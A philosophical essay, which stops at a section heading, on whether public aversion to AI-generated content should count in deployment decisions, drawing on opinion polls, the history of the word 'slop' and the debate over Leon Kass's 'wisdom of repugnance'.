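# Should aversion to AI-generated content count in decisions about AI deployment?

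## What people object to in AI-generated content, and what it would mean for the objection to count

Many people react badly to AI-generated text, images, music and conversation. Some find the material poor. Others object even when they cannot tell it from human work, and some think it wrong to use AI for certain purposes whatever the benefits. Aversion here means any negative reaction to AI content or AI agents that makes a person want to avoid them. Much of the public feels some aversion to AI, and it is not obvious how much weight companies, schools, hospitals and governments should give it when deciding where to use AI. Philosophers have had a version of this argument before, most famously over human cloning, where the bioethicist Leon Kass held that repugnance can reveal a wrong.

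*From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked how people would react if they learned that AI had made a painting they really liked. About half said they would like the painting less, even though the picture itself would be unchanged, and almost as many said their view would stay the same. Pew also asked about six other discoveries of the same kind.

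| What the person finds out | Would feel worse about it | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| AI will decide on their loan application | 57% | 35% |
| AI wrote a news article that informed them | 56% | 36% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| AI recommended a promising medical treatment | 45% | 41% |
| The customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% |
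| AI created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Age made a large difference in the arts, where 66% of adults under 30 said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. People may be bad at predicting their reactions to imagined cases like these, so experiments that put true or false labels on real work are better evidence of the label's own effect.

### Kinds of aversion and kinds of objection

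The same piece of AI content can provoke different states of mind. People used Sora 2, a video model from OpenAI that no longer operates, to make clips of dead celebrities. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) mentions that the clips drove the families of Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. to fight for their relatives' dignity. One viewer may simply dislike such a clip, the way they might dislike a song. Another may feel disgust, a revulsion that psychologists first studied as a response to contamination such as rotten food. A third may feel repugnance, a strong feeling that the practice is wrong, which the person often cannot fully explain. A fourth may hold a moralised attitude, opposing the clips as a matter of right and wrong, perhaps calmly, and thinking that other people should not make them either.

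Disgust and moral objection often occur together, but a person can feel disgust at a photograph of surgery and have no moral objection to surgery. The distinction matters to a company because a better product may win over people who merely dislike the current one, while a moral objection may remain after any improvement. Surveys of moralisation try to tell the two apart by asking whether people would still object however large the benefits were.

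What the objection is about also matters, and many complaints are about the content. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, from January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted the complaints by theme. Users pointed to merged anatomies and distorted faces, an exit sign that read "expror", and stories in which characters acquire money or change location without explanation. They also objected to invented celebrity deaths and a steady supply of videos of animals suffering. The sample consists of people who already use the phrase, some of them on forums devoted to mocking AI output, so it shows the range of complaints but not how common each one is. Complaints about sameness and volume are also about content. Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" AI-generated tracks after artists and users complained.

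Other people object to the content's provenance, meaning who or what made it, rather than to its qualities. The painting is a clear example, because the person liked everything about it except where it came from.

People also object to the effects of producing and spreading AI-generated content: lost work for illustrators and actors, the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, and deception. In an October 2026 Scripps News/Talker Research poll, 43% of voters said AI political ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Some voters may not have realised they were fooled, and others may wrongly think they were, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

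One survey helps separate some of these objections. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), conducted with Bentley University, 75% of adults accepted businesses using AI to brainstorm or draft advertisements if they clearly disclosed it, and 53% accepted AI for the final text, images or video. But 62% said it was unacceptable to use AI to create people or voices in ads, even with clear disclosure. Disclosure addresses most of the worry about deception, so most of that 62% must object for another reason. They may be concerned about actors' jobs or about provenance, but the survey doesn't show which.

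### Where the word "slop" comes from

"Slop" is the usual insult for low-quality AI content produced in quantity. Merriam-Webster made it the Word of the Year for 2025 and defined it in similar terms (Fortune, 2025). The dictionary's publisher dates the word to the 1700s, when it meant soft mud. By the 1800s it meant food waste, as in pig slop, and then rubbish in general (DW, 2025). Li and Banks trace it further back, to around 1400 and Old English words for dung and slime. They also found people on the anonymous forum 4chan using it from 2010 onwards for films and other culture they thought lazy and samey, and they say the label moved from there to AI images.

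*Word: Slop*, a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives dated examples of "slop" in its AI sense. The journalist Robert Evans wrote of "AI-generated slop" in Rolling Stone in January 2024. On 6 May 2024 an X user called deepfates remarked that "slop" was becoming a term of art, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took this up in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison 2024), which did much to popularise the term. His complaint is narrow. He likes and uses language models and does not think all AI content is slop, but he finds it rude to share AI output with other people without having reviewed it. In his posts tagged "slop", he later defined it as content that is both "unrequested and unreviewed".

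The dictionary puts the fault in the content, while Willison puts it in the behaviour of whoever passes it on. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a review of the definitions, points out this split and adds that the word "slop" combines a kind of content, a condemnation of it and a suggestion about what to do. The review recommends separating all of these, as the philosopher A. W. Eaton did for the debate about pornography. That seems right. Not everybody accepts the condemnation. Kommers and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, argue that slop has legitimate social functions and meets demand that human makers cannot. Neither definition covers an AI-generated painting that a person chose to look at and enjoyed, and aversion to AI is hardest to explain in such cases.

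### What the polls show

Americans have become more negative about AI while their use of it has grown quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel overall. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently. Nearly all of the rise had happened by the summer of 2023, and the share has barely changed since.

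Young adults are the exception. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which draws on the same June survey, 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%.

Later polls had similar results. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Bentley and Gallup found that the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning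 to about its 2023 level (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

Meanwhile, 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, 33% used chatbots, though Pew has since changed the question. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

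People who complain about AI probably mean it, but they want AI for some things and not others. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 people in April, only 20% would not consider using AI to look up an answer to a question, but 52% would not consider using it to write an email to someone. Familiarity with AI does not remove the negative view either. On one of the questions about AI's impact in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), heavy users were more favourable than non-users but still leaned negative, 34% to 23%.

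Hardly any of these polls measure aversion as such, which is a real weakness for the present question. Someone who fears for their job and someone who finds AI pictures revolting could both answer "more concerned than excited". In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 83% of non-users gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% gave worries about their personal information and 76% gave distrust of the accuracy. Pew offered respondents five reasons, and none of them was that using a chatbot is wrong.

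### The decisions at stake

A deployment decision is a choice by a company, an institution or a state about whether, where and on what terms to use an AI system. Aversion could be relevant to several such decisions, which differ a good deal in how much they would burden people who do not share it.

A ban is the most demanding measure, because it also binds people who like what is banned. A narrower step is to keep AI out of certain roles, and people's views of AI often do depend on its role. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey in which 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI in administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance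 claims.

Labelling is a less demanding measure, since it leaves the content in place and tells people what made it. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reports that in a 2025 Pew survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to know whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident they could tell the difference themselves. An opt-out goes further by letting people act on that information. Pinterest, for example, has built filters for AI-generated images. Facebook treats AI content like any other and lets each user's likes and shares determine how much of it appears. This is only a weak form of opt-out, since Li and Banks cite research in which users often found the "Not interested" button ineffective.

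The last decision is the model developer's choice of what the model does when nobody has given it more specific instructions. If a user requests a condolence note, for example, the developer could have the model write the whole note at once or first prompt the user for a memory of the person who died.

### Three ways for aversion to count

Suppose a funeral home plans to send bereaved families condolence letters written by an AI model, and most people in the town say the idea revolts them. The owner could take their revulsion seriously for three reasons.

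The revulsion might be evidence that the letters are wrong. Perhaps condolence is worth having only from someone who has thought about the death, and people sense this before they can put it into words. The strength of the evidence then depends on how reliable the feeling is. One perceptive mourner might be enough, and a thousand people who all picked up the feeling from one viral post would provide little more evidence than the first of them. If the feeling is right, the letters are wrong even when a family never learns where its letter came from. The owner could reply with a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief loses support because the process that caused it does not track the truth. If the revulsion is only a general unease about new machines, it is not evidence about the letters.

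The revulsion might instead be a harm to the person who feels it. A widow who recoils when she opens the letter has a worse day, whether or not her reaction makes sense. On this view, the owner can weigh how many people recoil, and how strongly, against the money saved and the comfort other families take from their letters. Oddly, secrecy would then prevent the harm for as long as it lasts, because a family that never finds out never recoils. The harm may also fade as people get used to the letters, though neither secrecy nor familiarity would remove a wrong.

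Finally, the townspeople might have a claim to a say. They might want to bar the town's cemetery from sending AI-generated letters, and think this is their decision, just as its opening hours are. They can make this claim without proving that the letters are wrong or that anyone suffers from them. But they must follow a fair procedure, even if it goes against them, and the question must be properly theirs to settle. The second condition is harder to meet, because a family that would welcome such a letter can answer that its mail is nobody else's business.

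Pew's 52% is poor evidence that any particular use of AI is wrong, because many of those people may have been thinking about jobs. It is only a rough guide to how much AI bothers people, since Pew asked which feeling was stronger, not how strong it was. It is slightly better evidence of what the public might want a say in, but being concerned doesn't mean supporting any particular rule. The AP-NORC result on human control is more relevant here because it is about what the government should do.

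People who call aversion to AI a bias usually mean that the feeling isn't evidence of anything. They may be right, but that wouldn't settle what the funeral home should do. The owner can think the revulsion is mistaken and still not want to cause it in bereaved people, or still think the town should be allowed to vote on its own cemetery.

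## The view that repugnance can reveal a wrong

If AI condolence letters are wrong, the townspeople who recoil from them have noticed the wrong before they can say what it is. The best-known defence of the idea that people can notice a wrong this way is *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, by Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Chicago. The New Republic published the essay in June 1997, a few months after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. President Clinton had banned federal funding for human cloning research and given a national commission ninety days to report on the ethics. Kass testified to the commission and wanted all human cloning banned.

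### Kass's argument against human cloning

Kass begins with how people reacted to human cloning. In the longer, law-review version of *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he notes that believers and atheists, scientists and the general public commonly called it "revolting", "grotesque" and the like. Even Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly the sheep, said he would find cloning a person offensive. People recoiled from particular prospects, such as a woman giving birth to her own twin, or parents ordering a copy of a child who had died.

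He then concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. He claims only that repugnance can be wise in "crucial cases", not that whatever disgusts people is wrong, so he needs to show that such cases exist.

Kass supports this with the examples of incest between father and daughter (even if both consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, cannibalism, rape and murder. He thinks nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these things, and that this doesn't make anyone's revulsion suspect. If someone explained the wrong of incest by the genetic risks of inbreeding, most of us would feel that they had missed the point. Few people would change their minds if the couple were infertile and ran no such risk. Kass concludes that in such cases repugnance expresses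 a "deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words.

Next Kass adds cloning to the list. He thinks cloning repels people because they sense at once a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is new. He also thinks the usual discussions of cloning leave those things out. People who see cloning as a neutral technique ask only whether the parents mean well. People who see it as a reproductive right ask whether everyone consented and nobody got hurt, and people who hope to improve the species ask about the quality of the babies. Kass wants to ask what it means to bring a child into the world, a question none of these groups asks.

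The last step in his argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to call widespread horror at cloning timidity or superstition. If cloning pollutes and perverts human procreation, he says, horror is the fitting response. Conversely, widespread horror is "prima facie evidence of foulness and violation", meaning evidence that stands until somebody rebuts it.

Kass also makes objections to cloning that readers can weigh without feeling any repugnance. He says people can put part of the wisdom in their horror into words, and he spends much of the essay trying to do so. He argues that a cloned child would be its parent's twin, and that people would always compare it with a life someone had already lived. He also argues that cloning would turn having children into manufacturing them, and would give parents a kind of despotism over a child whose genes they had picked. He adds that the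 first attempts would be unethical experiments, given that Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb.

The argument from repugnance has a gap at the word "conversely". People may recoil from every serious wrong and still recoil from a great many harmless things, and in that case their recoiling proves little. Similarly, everyone with measles has a fever, but most people with a fever don't have measles. We can't learn from Kass's list how often people recoil from harmless things, because it contains only things that his readers already think wrong.

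The list also mixes two kinds of case. There are good arguments against rape and murder, which do terrible harm to people who have not consented to it. Those arguments may not match the strength of the horror people feel, but they do show that the acts are wrong. Consensual incest is a better example for Kass, because people remain convinced that it is wrong even when the usual reasons don't apply. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) compares his view with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", in which people keep condemning harmless incest between siblings after losing every argument they offer. Haidt's finding shows that people do judge in the way Kass describes, but not that their judgment reflects deep wisdom, since people with no reasons at all would be equally unable to explain themselves.

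### Midgley on spelling the feeling out

Mary Midgley, a British moral philosopher, also defended the "yuk factor", but she expected more from anyone who appeals to it. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity*, Midgley (2000) argued that repugnance sometimes has legitimate objections at its root, which people can spell out over time, weigh, and either endorse or dismiss. She thought they should not dismiss the reaction at the outset as "mere feeling". She saw feeling and reasoning as parts of a single process, so someone who calls a new kind of animal monstrous is making a claim that others can understand and dispute. Sometimes there turns out to be nothing behind the claim, as when a person traces a horror of cats to a bad childhood experience rather than to anything about cats.

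Cattle breeding gives an example of how to do this. Belgian Blues are so muscular that vets deliver over 90% of the calves by caesarean section, and many people find the animals revolting. Someone explaining this reaction might first mention the bulging veins, which are no reason to stop breeding the cattle. They might then say that breeders have produced an animal that can hardly give birth without a surgeon, which is a reason to stop, even for people who like how the cattle look.

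Kass and Midgley differ most over repugnance that nobody can fully put into words. Kass is willing to trust it, while Midgley would keep looking for an explanation and accept that the feeling may be a mistake. Her version is easier to defend, but it requires more work from the person who feels the repugnance.

### The same argument about AI writing

Since 2025 several writers have argued about AI content much as Kass argued about cloning. One is Megan Agathon, who studied philosophy and runs an AI start-up. She begins with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos that Meta launched in September 2025 and that disgusted viewers. In *The Platonic Case Against AI Slop*, Agathon (2025) asks whether that first revulsion "represents genuine wisdom", and draws on Plato to argue that it does. Plato thought that a painted bed was further from reality than a carpenter's bed, and that people who live among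 imitations lose their feel for the real thing. Agathon argues that an AI image is further still from reality, because the model learned only from pictures.

Agathon cites as evidence a 2024 study in Nature, in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained AI models on the output of earlier models. The models lost rare patterns first and drifted towards the average. After nine generations, a language model was listing jackrabbits of different colours in what should have been a passage about architecture. She expects something similar to happen to viewers, because people come to like what they see often and find average images easy to take in.

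The argument is weakest where it moves from models to viewers. Shumailov and colleagues studied only models, and the leading models have kept improving while AI text spread across the web. The psychology of repeated exposure is more relevant, but it applies to any repetitive content, including content made by people. Agathon's conclusion is also narrower than her opening suggests. She objects to endless automated feeds, but she approves of AI work that a person has selected and revised, and she says that consuming AI content isn't immoral in itself.

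Thai Vo-Nhu, a researcher in comparative ethics, discusses a case very like the funeral home's in *The Thief of Virtue* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The post begins with the nausea of reading a condolence note by ChatGPT. Vo-Nhu says arguments about copyright and misinformation don't explain the nausea, much as Kass said that arguments about rights and consent don't explain the horror of cloning. Vo-Nhu explains it using Confucius, who called the "village worthy" a thief of virtue. Unlike an ordinary hypocrite, who hides bad motives behind good manners, the village worthy says whatever the neighbours like to hear and has nothing behind the manners. In one of Vo-Nhu's examples, a writer used a funeral directors' software platform to draft a notice for a dead parent, and the AI added a line about her joy in playing the piano, though she had never owned or played one.

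One could object that a language model has no character, hollow or otherwise, and that the fault lies with whoever uses it. Vo-Nhu replies that a language model, unlike a forger's pen, supplies the pleasing, empty phrases itself. The printed sympathy card is a harder test for the theory. A stranger wrote the verse for money, with nobody in particular in mind, yet few people feel sick when they open one. Perhaps that is because everybody knows where the verse came from. If so, the trouble with the AI letter is that it passes for the sender's own words, and the funeral home could solve the problem by saying who or what wrote it. If people still recoiled from a labelled letter, the figure of the village worthy would not explain why.

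Other writers say that AI text treats the reader unfairly. James O'Sullivan, in *I am so f**king sick of AI slop*, describes a contract in which the writer works to organise some thoughts and the reader works to follow them. A PhD applicant who submits a personal statement written by a chatbot breaks that contract. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop* makes the same complaint and adds that readers now spend effort working out whether something is synthetic. This is a real reason to object, close to Willison's point that sharing unreviewed AI output is rude, and it holds whether or not anybody feels disgusted. But it doesn't cover everything people dislike, such as a statement that an applicant spent a week revising with a chatbot's help, or the AI painting in Pew's survey, which the viewer had enjoyed.

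People sometimes find the reason for a feeling only after having it. In *Stop Sending Me Slop*, a parent recalls being repelled by the regular emails from a daughter's college and taking a while to realise why. The emails mixed campus news with filler articles, such as a list of 16 life skills, from a company selling "AI-powered parent engagement". The parent seems to have detected a fault before being able to name it. But such lists were tiresome well before chatbots existed, and the parent may have been reacting to the blandness, or to a college paying a company to write to families. The parent probably noticed something wrong, but it does not follow that the fault was the use of AI.

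Louise Chapman, the founder of an academic editing company, makes the boldest claim. In Lex Academic's *AI and 'the ick'*, she describes the ick as a natural and presumably evolved response that turns a person towards something "sounder and safer", and she thinks people of cultivated taste feel it more strongly. Her other examples of the ick include reactions to noisy eating and to looking at a phone over lunch. These are bad manners at most, so if they also cause the ick, a reader who feels it at AI prose can't tell from the feeling whether the prose is wrong or only unpleasant. Kass's view has the same problem. McConnell and Kennett point out that he also finds licking an ice cream in public unacceptable because the sight disgusts him.

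### Repugnances that faded

Kass admits that people now accept some things they once found repugnant, and his critics have supplied examples. In *How Wise Is Repugnance?* the economist Bryan Caplan lists vaccination, dissection, religious toleration, caesareans and interracial marriage, among others. McConnell and Kennett add votes for women. In a 1912 debate in the House of Commons, Viscount Helmsley called the conduct of the militant campaigners "little short of nauseating". He was complaining partly about their use of force, but McConnell and Kennett think that much of this kind of repugnance was a reaction to strangeness, or to a threat to the privileges of white men.

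The critics chose cases where repugnance failed, just as Kass chose cases where it succeeded, and neither side has counted how often each happens. But the critics have shown that a sincere and widespread moral revulsion can be wrong, which is all they have to show. Kass therefore needs a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish. He says that people recoil from cloning for reasons other than its novelty, but he doesn't say how they could know this about themselves. McConnell and Kennett think he must be assuming that moral repugnance has a distinctive feel that nobody could mistake for unease at something new, and they doubt that it does.

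Caplan would instead judge repugnance by its circumstances, discounting it when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the insides of the body, when other people encourage the reaction, and when we easily get used to the thing. He says human cloning meets all four conditions. AI prose doesn't meet the bodily condition, but it is fairly new and many people encourage disgust at it.

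It is less clear that getting used to something should count against the original feeling. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything, "the beast!" Agathon thinks people can resist AI slop only until they get used to it, after which they will prefer it. A commenter on Caplan's post makes the same point with soldiers in the Second World War, who got used to committing atrocities and boasted about them in letters home. So when repugnance fades, people may have corrected a mistake or stopped noticing a wrong, and the fading alone doesn't show which. People could see that test-tube babies and their parents were fine, whereas the soldiers' victims were dead even after the soldiers got used to killing. In both cases what matters is how the practice affects people, and one can investigate that at any stage, however anybody feels.

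### Does repugnance teach us what to value?

A deeper difficulty is where the authority of disgust could come from. Giubilini (2016), in *What in the World Is Moral Disgust?*, argues that defenders of disgust have to avoid three mistakes: arguing in a circle, inferring what is good from what is natural, and making disgust redundant. Fileva (2020), in *You Disgust Me. Or Do You?*, explains the worry about circularity and redundancy. If we say we know a disgusting practice is wrong because it disgusts us, we are arguing in a circle, and if we have some other reason to think it wrong, we don't need the disgust.

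McConnell and Kennett put a similar question to Kass and find that he answers it both ways. When he writes of a wisdom beyond reason's power to articulate, he seems to mean that people learn what to hold dear by being repelled. But he also calls horror the fitting response to pollution, which requires an idea of what counts as pollution before anyone feels horror at it. In a later book he accepts that surgeons are right to overcome their repugnance at cutting into a body, because they are protecting it from something worse. So he accepts that reason can overrule repugnance in surgery, but he doesn't explain why it can't do so in cloning.

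Most people who write about moral disgust assume that it follows from values a person already holds. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance* (2025), a paper about engineered materials that contain living cells, defines moral disgust as repulsion at a perceived violation of what we value or believe to be right, and gives racism and corruption as examples. Hauskeller (2006), in *Moral Disgust*, is much more sympathetic to Kass, but he too describes moral disgust as the expression of a disapproval, one that is very strong and that argument cannot fully capture. If disgust expresses a disapproval that the person already has, it can't be separate evidence that the disapproval is right.

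Fileva gives an example from the film *Black Book*, in which a Jewish woman in hiding goes to a party at the local Nazi headquarters and sees the man responsible for her parents' deaths playing the piano. She goes to the bathroom and vomits. Fileva rightly takes the scene to show that a moral cause can produce real physical disgust. But the woman already knows what the man has done, so she learns nothing new about him from being sick.

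Repugnance can still be useful, because people often have values that they haven't yet connected with the case in front of them. McConnell and Kennett borrow an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily has always believed that she should do a PhD in chemistry, but her studies make her restless and sad. She quits, and feels lazy and irrational for it. She sees only later that the programme never suited her talents or character, and that her feelings, which depended on things she already cared about, had been responding to the mismatch all along.

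McConnell and Kennett then change the ending so that Emily later realises her restlessness came from stereotypes about women in science, which she now rejects. She would have felt the same when she quit, so she could not have known from the feeling alone whether to trust it. Similarly, one mourner may recoil from an AI condolence letter because she values a friend's attention and senses that it is missing, while another may do so because AI reminds her of low-quality advertising. They would have to think about why they recoiled to discover which of them had noticed something about the letter.

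### Repugnance as fallible evidence

A more modest version of Kass's view treats repugnance as fallible evidence and a good reason to investigate, without Kass's claim that it is authoritative. Fileva holds that moral disgust, like other moral emotions, has defeasible authority, which means that it counts for something until a better reason defeats it. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that disgust has a proper place in moral thinking because people often feel it at cheating, exploitation and other betrayals of trust. Plakias, in *The response model of moral disgust* (2018), is more cautious and treats disgust as a sometimes fitting response to broken norms, but does not expect it to justify the judgement that something is wrong.

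Giubilini (2015), in *Don't Mind the Gap*, challenges people who want to ignore disgust altogether by showing that supporters of human enhancement also rely on intuitions. Many of them think it wrong to conceive a child with a mild disease when waiting a few months would mean having a healthy one. They struggle to explain why, because the healthy child would be a different child, and the one with the disease would otherwise never exist. They keep the intuition anyway and build on it. If an unexplained intuition is acceptable there, nobody can reject disgust simply because it comes without an argument. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick goes further and holds that all moral judgement involves emotion as well as reason.

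Roache and Clarke say in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* that intuitions are often, but not always, a reliable guide. McConnell and Kennett think that whether an intuition is reliable depends mostly on training. Trainee surgeons learn to discount their disgust at blood, and after enough operations they stop feeling it. A shark can't adjust in this way and keeps taking the bait. On this account, people should trust an intuition when experience and reflection have shaped it, but nobody has that experience with a new technology.

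That is a strong point against Kass on cloning, because nobody had seen it. It is weaker against aversion to AI condolence letters, because people have been writing to the bereaved for centuries, even though the technology is new. Someone who received forty letters after losing a parent may be a good judge of what makes one worth having, but has no special insight into whether a hospital should use AI to schedule its operating theatres. So a defender of the modest view should give more weight to disgust at AI's intrusion into familiar human dealings than to disgust at AI as such.

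This view is a tempered kind of rationalism. It holds that a moral conclusion needs a justification other people can follow, but that feelings can help us find one. McConnell and Kennett similarly hold that repugnance may alert us to proceed with caution but can't settle the question.

An invented example shows how much evidence disgust can provide that a practice is wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new practices are wrong and the other 800 are harmless, so any one of them has a 20% chance of being wrong. If people feel disgust at 80% of the wrong practices and half of the harmless ones, they feel disgust at 160 wrong practices and 400 harmless ones. A practice that disgusts people then has about a 29% chance of being wrong (160 out of 560). The table shows how this percentage changes if people are more or less easily disgusted.

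| Share of harmless practices that disgust people | Wrong practices that disgust people | Harmless practices that disgust people | Chance that a disgusting practice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 160 | 600 | 21% |
| 50% | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

In the top row, people feel disgust at four out of five wrongs, but also at nearly as large a share of the harmless practices, so their disgust is almost worthless as evidence. This is a numerical example of the gap in Kass's "conversely". Disgust would make a wrong more likely than not only if people felt it at fewer than 20% of the harmless practices. Nobody knows the true figure, but the long list of repugnances that have faded doesn't suggest that it is low.

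The result also depends on how many new practices in a field are wrong to begin with. If half were wrong, the same disgust that gave a 29% chance of wrongness would give about 62%. A person who already has good reasons to worry about AI companions for children, say, should therefore take revulsion at a particular product more seriously than someone without such reasons. A lack of disgust is evidence too. In the middle row, a practice that does not disgust people has only a 9% chance of being wrong.

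How to act on a 29% chance depends on the stakes. It would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, but it could be a good reason to delay something irreversible, which is how Kass saw human cloning. A funeral home can cancel its letters next week, so 29% is a reason for the owner to ask some questions first, and perhaps to start with a few families who have said they don't mind.

### Why a thousand people are not a thousand witnesses

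Kass gives particular weight to widespread repugnance. A thousand disgusted people would be better evidence than one if they were independent witnesses, meaning that nothing except whether the practice is wrong makes their reactions go together. If the percentages in the middle row of the table apply to each person separately, one person recoiling raises the chance of a wrong from 20% to 29%. Three independent people recoiling would raise it to 51%, ten to 96%, and a thousand to almost 100%.

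Independent witnesses who feel no disgust also count as evidence, but campaigners tend to leave them out. If only five people in ten recoil, the chance that the practice is wrong falls to about 3%, because ten independent people would very rarely split evenly over a real wrong that disgusts 80% of people. Anyone who treats public disgust as many separate observations therefore has to accept that a divided public is evidence against the practice being wrong.

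People's reactions are far from independent. Neighbours grow up with the same customs, read the same news and share a general human wariness of unfamiliar things. If one of these common causes determines how the whole town reacts, and makes it recoil from 80% of wrong practices and half of harmless ones, then the chance that the practice is wrong is 29% with a thousand disgusted residents, the same as with one. The other 999 rule out the possibility that the first resident's disgust was a personal quirk, but not that everybody shares the same error. Such shared errors are how whole societies could feel sure that interracial marriage was revolting.

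Disgust at AI content has obvious shared causes. The word "slop" spread largely from a couple of posts, as Scientific American also recounts, and anyone who adopts the word also adopts the condemnation it carries. Public comment threads add to this influence, because people can read everyone else's reaction before they add their own. Caplan compares this to a class of children who all go "eew" together when they watch someone eat a chocolate-covered insect, though they would probably be less judgemental one at a time.

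Some agreement is better evidence than this. Kass had a point when he mentioned that Wilmut found the idea of cloning people offensive, since Wilmut had more reason than most to be relaxed about cloning. The equivalent for AI would be someone who uses it all day and likes it, but would never let it write to a grieving friend. It would also help to hear from people in countries where the argument about slop never caught on, or from people who wrote down their reaction before they saw anyone else's. The reasons any of these people give would still call for some caution, because Haidt's work suggests that people often find their reasons after making up their minds. Even so, the funeral director would learn more about whether the letters are wrong from a dozen bereaved families, asked one at a time before the local paper runs the story, than from a petition with a thousand names.

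## The view that repugnance should be discounted

Some philosophers would tell the funeral director to ignore both the petition and the dozen families' disgust. They hold that disgust is not evidence that a practice is wrong, though a disgusted person may have other evidence. They would be right if people were as likely to feel disgust at a practice that isn't wrong as at one that is.

### Nussbaum on contamination and anger

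In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) holds that emotions contain thoughts, which we can assess as we would any other beliefs. A frightened person thinks there is danger, an angry person thinks somebody has done a wrongful harm, and a disgusted person thinks something will contaminate them. Nussbaum does not object to emotion in public life, but she considers the thought behind disgust unreliable in social life and especially in law.

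She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who gave people two vials with the same smell of decay and told them that one held cheese and the other faeces. They usually liked the smell they thought was cheese and were repelled by the one they thought was faeces. People also refuse to eat sterilised cockroaches, soup from a sterile bedpan, or chocolate fudge in the shape of dog faeces. But they will accept a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, so they are not simply avoiding danger. Their disgust depends on where the thing came from, what has touched it and what it resembles. Rozin calls this "sympathetic magic".

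The vials are a little like the painting in Pew's survey, which many people expected to like less once they knew its source. But people can have good reasons to care about a thing's origin, for example if a bicycle was stolen. Rozin's results show that knowing a thing's origin can change how it seems, but not that everyone who cares about origins is thinking magically.

Nussbaum also argues that faeces, corpses and most bodily fluids disgust us because they remind us that we are animals and will decay, and we would like to be something else. She calls this wish irrational, since nobody can fulfil it, and says it has done great harm. Dominant groups have tried to distance themselves from their own bodies and feel cleaner by attributing sliminess, stench and decay to other people. Anti-Semitic propaganda portrayed Jews as soft, sticky parasites, and medical writers compared them to tumours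 and bacilli. Many cultures have treated women's bodies as a source of pollution, and the Indian caste system made outcasts of the people who cleaned latrines.

Anger can be mistaken too, but other people can check whether the harm happened, who caused it, and whether it was self-defence. If the claim behind the anger holds up, they have a reason to be angry as well. Nussbaum contrasts this with trying to persuade someone that bats are disgusting. We could mention the wet mouth and the rodent-like body, but if the person doesn't mind those, we have no further reasons to offer.

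She gives a political example from Colorado, where campaigners wanted to stop local governments from outlawing discrimination against gay people. They circulated pamphlets alleging that gay men ate faeces and drank blood. But in court they testified about "special rights" and dangers to society, and their opponents brought up the pamphlets. The campaigners seem to have known that their appeal to disgust would not be accepted as a reason.

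A funeral director can investigate a mourner's complaint that an AI-generated letter was passed off as coming from someone who cared, but he has nothing to check if she says only that the letter makes her feel sick. Midgley would encourage her to keep talking until she found a reason. Nussbaum could agree, but would give weight only to the reason.

She accepts that disgust has its uses. When Sanchez asked her in *Discussing Disgust* whether disgust that looks irrational might still serve an evolved function, she agreed that it is a good rule not to drink milk that smells disgusting. But she denied that this tells us anything about disgust at groups of people.

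### Kelly on false alarms

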